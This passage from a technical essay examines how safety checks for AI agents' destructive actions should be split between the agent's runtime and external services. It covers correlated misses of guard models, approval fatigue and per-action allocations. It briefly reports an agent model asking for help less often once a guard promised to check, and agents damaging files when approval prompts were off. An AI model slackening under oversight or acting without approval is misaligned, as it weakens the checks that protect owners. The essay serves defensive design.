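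The labels may become more precise. At present, a tool that lists files with one setting and deletes them with another has a single label for both. The Model Context Protocol (2026) group that studies the labels lists draft proposals on trust labels and "preflight checks", and asks whether labels should be able to change from one call to the next. A label for each call would give the runtime more information about what it was approving, but the server would still write the label. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which summarizes the standard's July revision, includes a change that should make reviews a little easier, because a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections.

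## When should the service and the runtime both check?

A company with accurate descriptions of its tools still has to decide how much its own runtime should check and how much to leave to the service. The usual advice is to check in both places. Engineers call this *defence in depth*, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines as having several protections, so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Checking in both places can mean three different arrangements, and each fails in a different way.

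*Duplicate checks* are meant to catch the same error. Suppose the runtime asks the owner to approve deleting a volume, and the host then emails the owner a link to confirm the deletion. A mistaken deletion goes through only if the owner approves it both times.

*Complementary checks* catch different errors. The runtime compares the deletion with what the owner asked for, so it can catch a misread instruction even when the token is valid. The host refuses any token that doesn't cover the volume, and it can catch a stolen token used from somebody else's computer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes layers of protection this way and warns designers not to treat them as substitutes. If the runtime's check fails, the host will carry out a misread instruction that comes with a valid token.

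A *joint check* works only if the runtime and the service each do their part. For example, the runtime has to send an idempotency key and the payment processor has to honour it.

Two duplicate checks that each catch 90% of mistakes together catch 99%, if their misses are unrelated. But if a runtime sends an idempotency key with 90% of its charges and the processors honour 90% of those keys, only 81% of charges are protected, because protection requires both steps.

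### What a second check is worth

Take the earlier example of 1,000 deletions, of which 5 are mistaken. A runtime check that misses 20% of mistakes leaves 1. Now suppose the host adds a grace period, during which people notice 90% of all mistaken deletions. (All these figures are illustrative.) How much this helps depends on how many they notice among the mistakes that the runtime missed:

| Share of the runtime's misses that people notice in time | Expected losses in 1,000 deletions |
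|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% (the misses are independent) | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 |

Every row is compatible with people noticing 90% of mistakes overall. At 1,000 deletions a year, the company would lose a volume about once in ten years if the misses were independent, and about once in two years if the last row applied.

The last row is also the worst case. A grace period without any runtime check would leave the same 0.5 mistakes (10% of 5). In that case, the runtime's check would save people some restorations but prevent no losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and points out that miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently.

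*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that searched the text of each action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that judged the same text.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
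| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Adding a third model from the same company reduced the shared misses only from 29 to 26, and models from different companies did little better. All four models together failed to stop 19 actions, counting those they passed to a person, but adding the rules cut this to 2.

A check's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to other checks. When Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud services, the rules alone missed a fifth fewer actions. But a group of three models also caught every action that the extension newly caught, so the rules and the models together caught no more than before.

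These results support using checks that work differently from each other, but they don't show that pattern rules are enough. The original rules missed 53% of the actions in one set, which mostly involved cloud systems. Yang found no link in the data between the rules' failures and the models' failures, but couldn't establish that they were independent. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, either.

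Passing an action to a person is also easy to overrate. One model handed over 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The higher rate applies if nobody answers the request or if the action goes ahead before anyone does.

### Why two checks miss the same mistake

Asking the same person twice is the easiest way to lose the benefit of a second check. The owner who thinks the "staging" volume holds only test data will approve its deletion in the runtime, then ignore the host's email with a restoration link for the same reason. Sending the email to the colleague who put the live shop's photos there would give the company a second chance to catch the mistake. An alarm that goes off when the shop's pictures stop loading would too, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believed about the volume.

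Two checks can also rely on the same source. If the agent wrongly describes the volume as "test data only", and both the runtime's prompt and the host's confirmation page repeat this, the owner reads the same error twice. A second reviewer who sees only the agent's request is not much more likely to catch it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The host should therefore fill its confirmation page from its own records.

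Some mistakes are hard for any check to catch. A volume that nobody has used for months looks safe to delete, and for the same reason nobody will miss it within 48 hours. If it holds the company's only copy of its old tax records, both checks will probably fail. Yang estimates that difficult cases explain 32% to 62% of the extra misses that models share, depending on the measure of difficulty, and leaves the cause of the rest open.

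Hospitals have long had two nurses verify a drug before one of them gives it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That 29% reduction is far smaller than one would expect if the second nurse independently caught most of the first one's errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports that some of these checks are truly independent, while in others the second nurse is "primed" to confirm, so a completed form doesn't prove that both nurses checked independently.

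### How a second check can do harm

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear facilities could make them less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises three reasons: the new guards may fail from the same cause as the old ones, each guard may work less carefully because there are others, and people may take more risks because they feel protected. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat a check that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets.

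A company that uses an agent may skip its own backups because the host has a grace period, while the host leaves out a preview because it expects runtimes to ask for approval. The M.I.T. programmers made a similar assumption about their gateways, and in Li's tests GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often after the guard had promised to check. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes the same problem in an English hospital trust. Under the trust's policy, the second signature was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but the nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. A tool contract can prevent this problem between companies by listing what the service does not check.

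Extra checks can also worsen the approval fatigue seen in Anthropic's testers. In an example in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a guard that asks for approval hundreds of times leads to a worse outcome than one that asks five times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without an approval prompt, in some cases because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

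A second layer can reduce the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that approving commands automatically inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. For an irreversible action outside the sandbox, the owner could approve the action once by signing the host's preview, and both the runtime and the host could verify the signature.

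Harm can also come from one layer acting without informing the other. Suppose a host automatically restores the old version of a shop's software when the new one produces too many errors:

1. The agent deploys version 8, which fails for some customers.
2. The host puts version 7 back but reports this only in its dashboard.
3. The agent asks which version is live, receives the answer "7" and concludes that its deployment never went through.
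4. It deploys version 8 again, and more customers get errors.

Each layer worked as intended, but the host should also have reported "version 8 withdrawn after errors" through the API. The runtime can cause similar trouble if it saves a copy of every volume before deletion, because a customer's personal data may then stay on the company's disk after the host has erased its own copy on time.

These harms are real, but their size is mostly unknown. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan that no public data existed on how much guards slacken as their number grows, and that the right number of guards depends heavily on what one assumes about this. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn considers it more plausible that each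 additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, in which case the force never becomes worthless.

A runtime and a service that both check correspond to two guards. If the guards miss threats independently, apart from the effect of slackening, together they stop 84% of threats under Sagan's assumption and 87% under Bunn's. Both figures are higher than the 75% for one guard, but well below the 94% that two would stop if neither slackened.

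### Two proposals for dividing the work

Koch sorts controls into four layers. The first sets objectives, the second limits the agent at design time, the third acts while the agent runs, and the fourth collects evidence for audits. He warns that runtime filtering usually can't make an agent safe if its designers gave it broad access to tools. He argues that even a runtime rule that works as written is a design failure if it belongs in another layer.

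Koch decides what belongs at runtime by asking whether the harm must be prevented beforehand, whether a machine can observe the relevant facts in time, and whether somebody can write the rule precisely. His example is an agent that buys supplies. Rules that restrict orders to approved vendors or require a person to approve purchases above €5,000 pass the test. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly fails because it needs too much judgement, so Koch leaves it to design, audits and human review.

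This supports limiting an agent's token before adding prompts, and the service has to enforce that limit. But Koch's layers don't include the service as a separate party, and his test doesn't cover who can observe the facts or whether the agent can bypass the rule. If an agent splits one purchase into two orders of €3,000, the runtime can add them up. But if employees and other agents buy from the same budget, only the purchasing system has the total, so a limit on the whole budget belongs there.

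Deletions pass one part of the test because they are hard to reverse, which favours stopping them at runtime, but they fail another because recognising a mistaken deletion takes judgement. Koch proposes sending unclear, high-impact decisions to a person, which works only if such requests are rare enough for the person to read.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make a stronger claim. They argue that no single layer can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home:

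| Layer | When it checks | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | A plan to enter rooms during rest hours |
| Operational | Once the robot knows the current situation | A visit to Room 15, which is closed for a medical procedure |
| Functional | While the robot moves | A collision with a resident who steps into the corridor |

The timing argument shows that some check has to happen at the commit, because a preview from 10:00 can't show what a colleague will move into the database at 10:05. But it doesn't settle who should act on the new information. A runtime could compare the request with the owner's words, get the current state from the host and then monitor the result, completing all three stages without the host enforcing anything. Bensalem and colleagues would say that such a runtime contains three hidden layers. That reply preserves their claim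 that three layers are necessary, but it makes the claim less useful for choosing between a runtime and a service.

Their first layer also has to finish before anyone checks the state of the environment. That is sometimes too early, because whether an action is wanted can depend on facts that arrive later. With the staging volume, only the host's records could show the owner that the live shop was using it.

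The three layers are complementary checks, since the robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. With illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, independent layers would all succeed only 79% of the time. It helps if their failures coincide, because more runs are then free of any failure. Coinciding failures are harmful with duplicate checks, where losses occur only when the checks fail together. The paper's figures need care, because one of its "lower bounds" is 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826 it gives for the same inputs.

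### Four actions

Some of the work can start with labeling destructive tools. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) class a tool as destructive if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Their rule is that the agent must propose any action that uses such a tool and wait for the user to confirm.

The runtime should enforce the rule in ordinary code. Kovalenko and Redchych found that a small model trained without seeing the labels learned to ask in response to particular tool names, and asked much less often with unfamiliar tools. Showing the model the labels helped only a little.

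One rule for every destructive tool is too coarse to decide what the service and the runtime should each do, so the allocation below treats four common actions separately. For each action, it covers five functions: whether the action is wanted, hits the right target, happens once, can be undone and has a known outcome. The allocation follows from which side has the knowledge each function needs and isn't taken from a published source.

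When an agent deletes a volume, the host can help most with undoing the deletion, while the runtime can help most with finding out whether anyone wanted it. The host should provide a preview showing the attached servers and the time of the last write, a version condition, a grace period, and a record of when the data will be gone. The runtime should ask what "clean up" means, show the owner the host's preview, and send the volume's permanent identifier with one key for that step of the plan. During the grace period, the runtime should check that everything else still works and report the deletion as pending.

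When an agent charges a card, the processor should honour an idempotency key on every charge, let the caller look up the charge by that key, and offer refunds. The runtime should save the key before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. Many processors can also reserve an amount before collecting it, which gives the runtime time to compare the price and payee with the order. Since a refund repairs much of the damage from a wrong amount, the processor and the runtime should first make sure the key works.

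Neither the mail service nor the runtime can undo an email after delivery, so both need safeguards before then. The service should accept a key for each message so that a retry doesn't send it twice, hold the message for a few minutes so that the sender can cancel it, and keep an up-to-date record of what it has sent. Many mail services will do only part of this, so the runtime should keep its own outbox, compare the recipients with the owner's instructions, and check whether any of the text came from a private file. It should also show the owner full addresses and, if two are plausible, send a harmless question before the actual message.

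**Deploying code** replaces the program that runs the live shop with a new version. The host can keep the old version and switch back within minutes, but this doesn't recall emails that the new version sent or restore a column that it dropped from the database. The host should release the new version to a small share of customers first, refuse the deployment if the live version has changed since the review, and report which version is running and why. The runtime should test the code, tie the owner's approval to the exact version, and treat any step that destroys data as a separate action with its own approval. Repeating a deployment is usually harmless, unless the program does something each time it starts, such as sending a newsletter.

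The functional layer proposed by Bensalem and colleagues fits deployment better than it fits the other three actions, because a gradual release leaves time to stop partway through, unlike an immediate deletion.

The table shows what remains exposed if one side does its part and the other does nothing.

| Action | If the service does nothing | If the runtime does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume | The data is gone at once unless the runtime could copy it first, and requests that bypass the runtime meet no safeguard | A valid request for the wrong volume succeeds, and the company has to notice before the grace period ends |
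| Charging a card | The runtime can't safely retry after a timeout, however careful it is | Each retry is a new charge, and the processor accepts a wrong price if the card covers it |
| Sending an email | The runtime can hold and check its own messages, but a lost reply may still lead to a second copy | The wrong person can receive a private file, and the few minutes for cancelling help only if somebody is watching |
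| Deploying code | Every customer gets a faulty version at once, and the company has to restore the old one itself | The host releases any program that runs without errors, including one that charges the wrong price |
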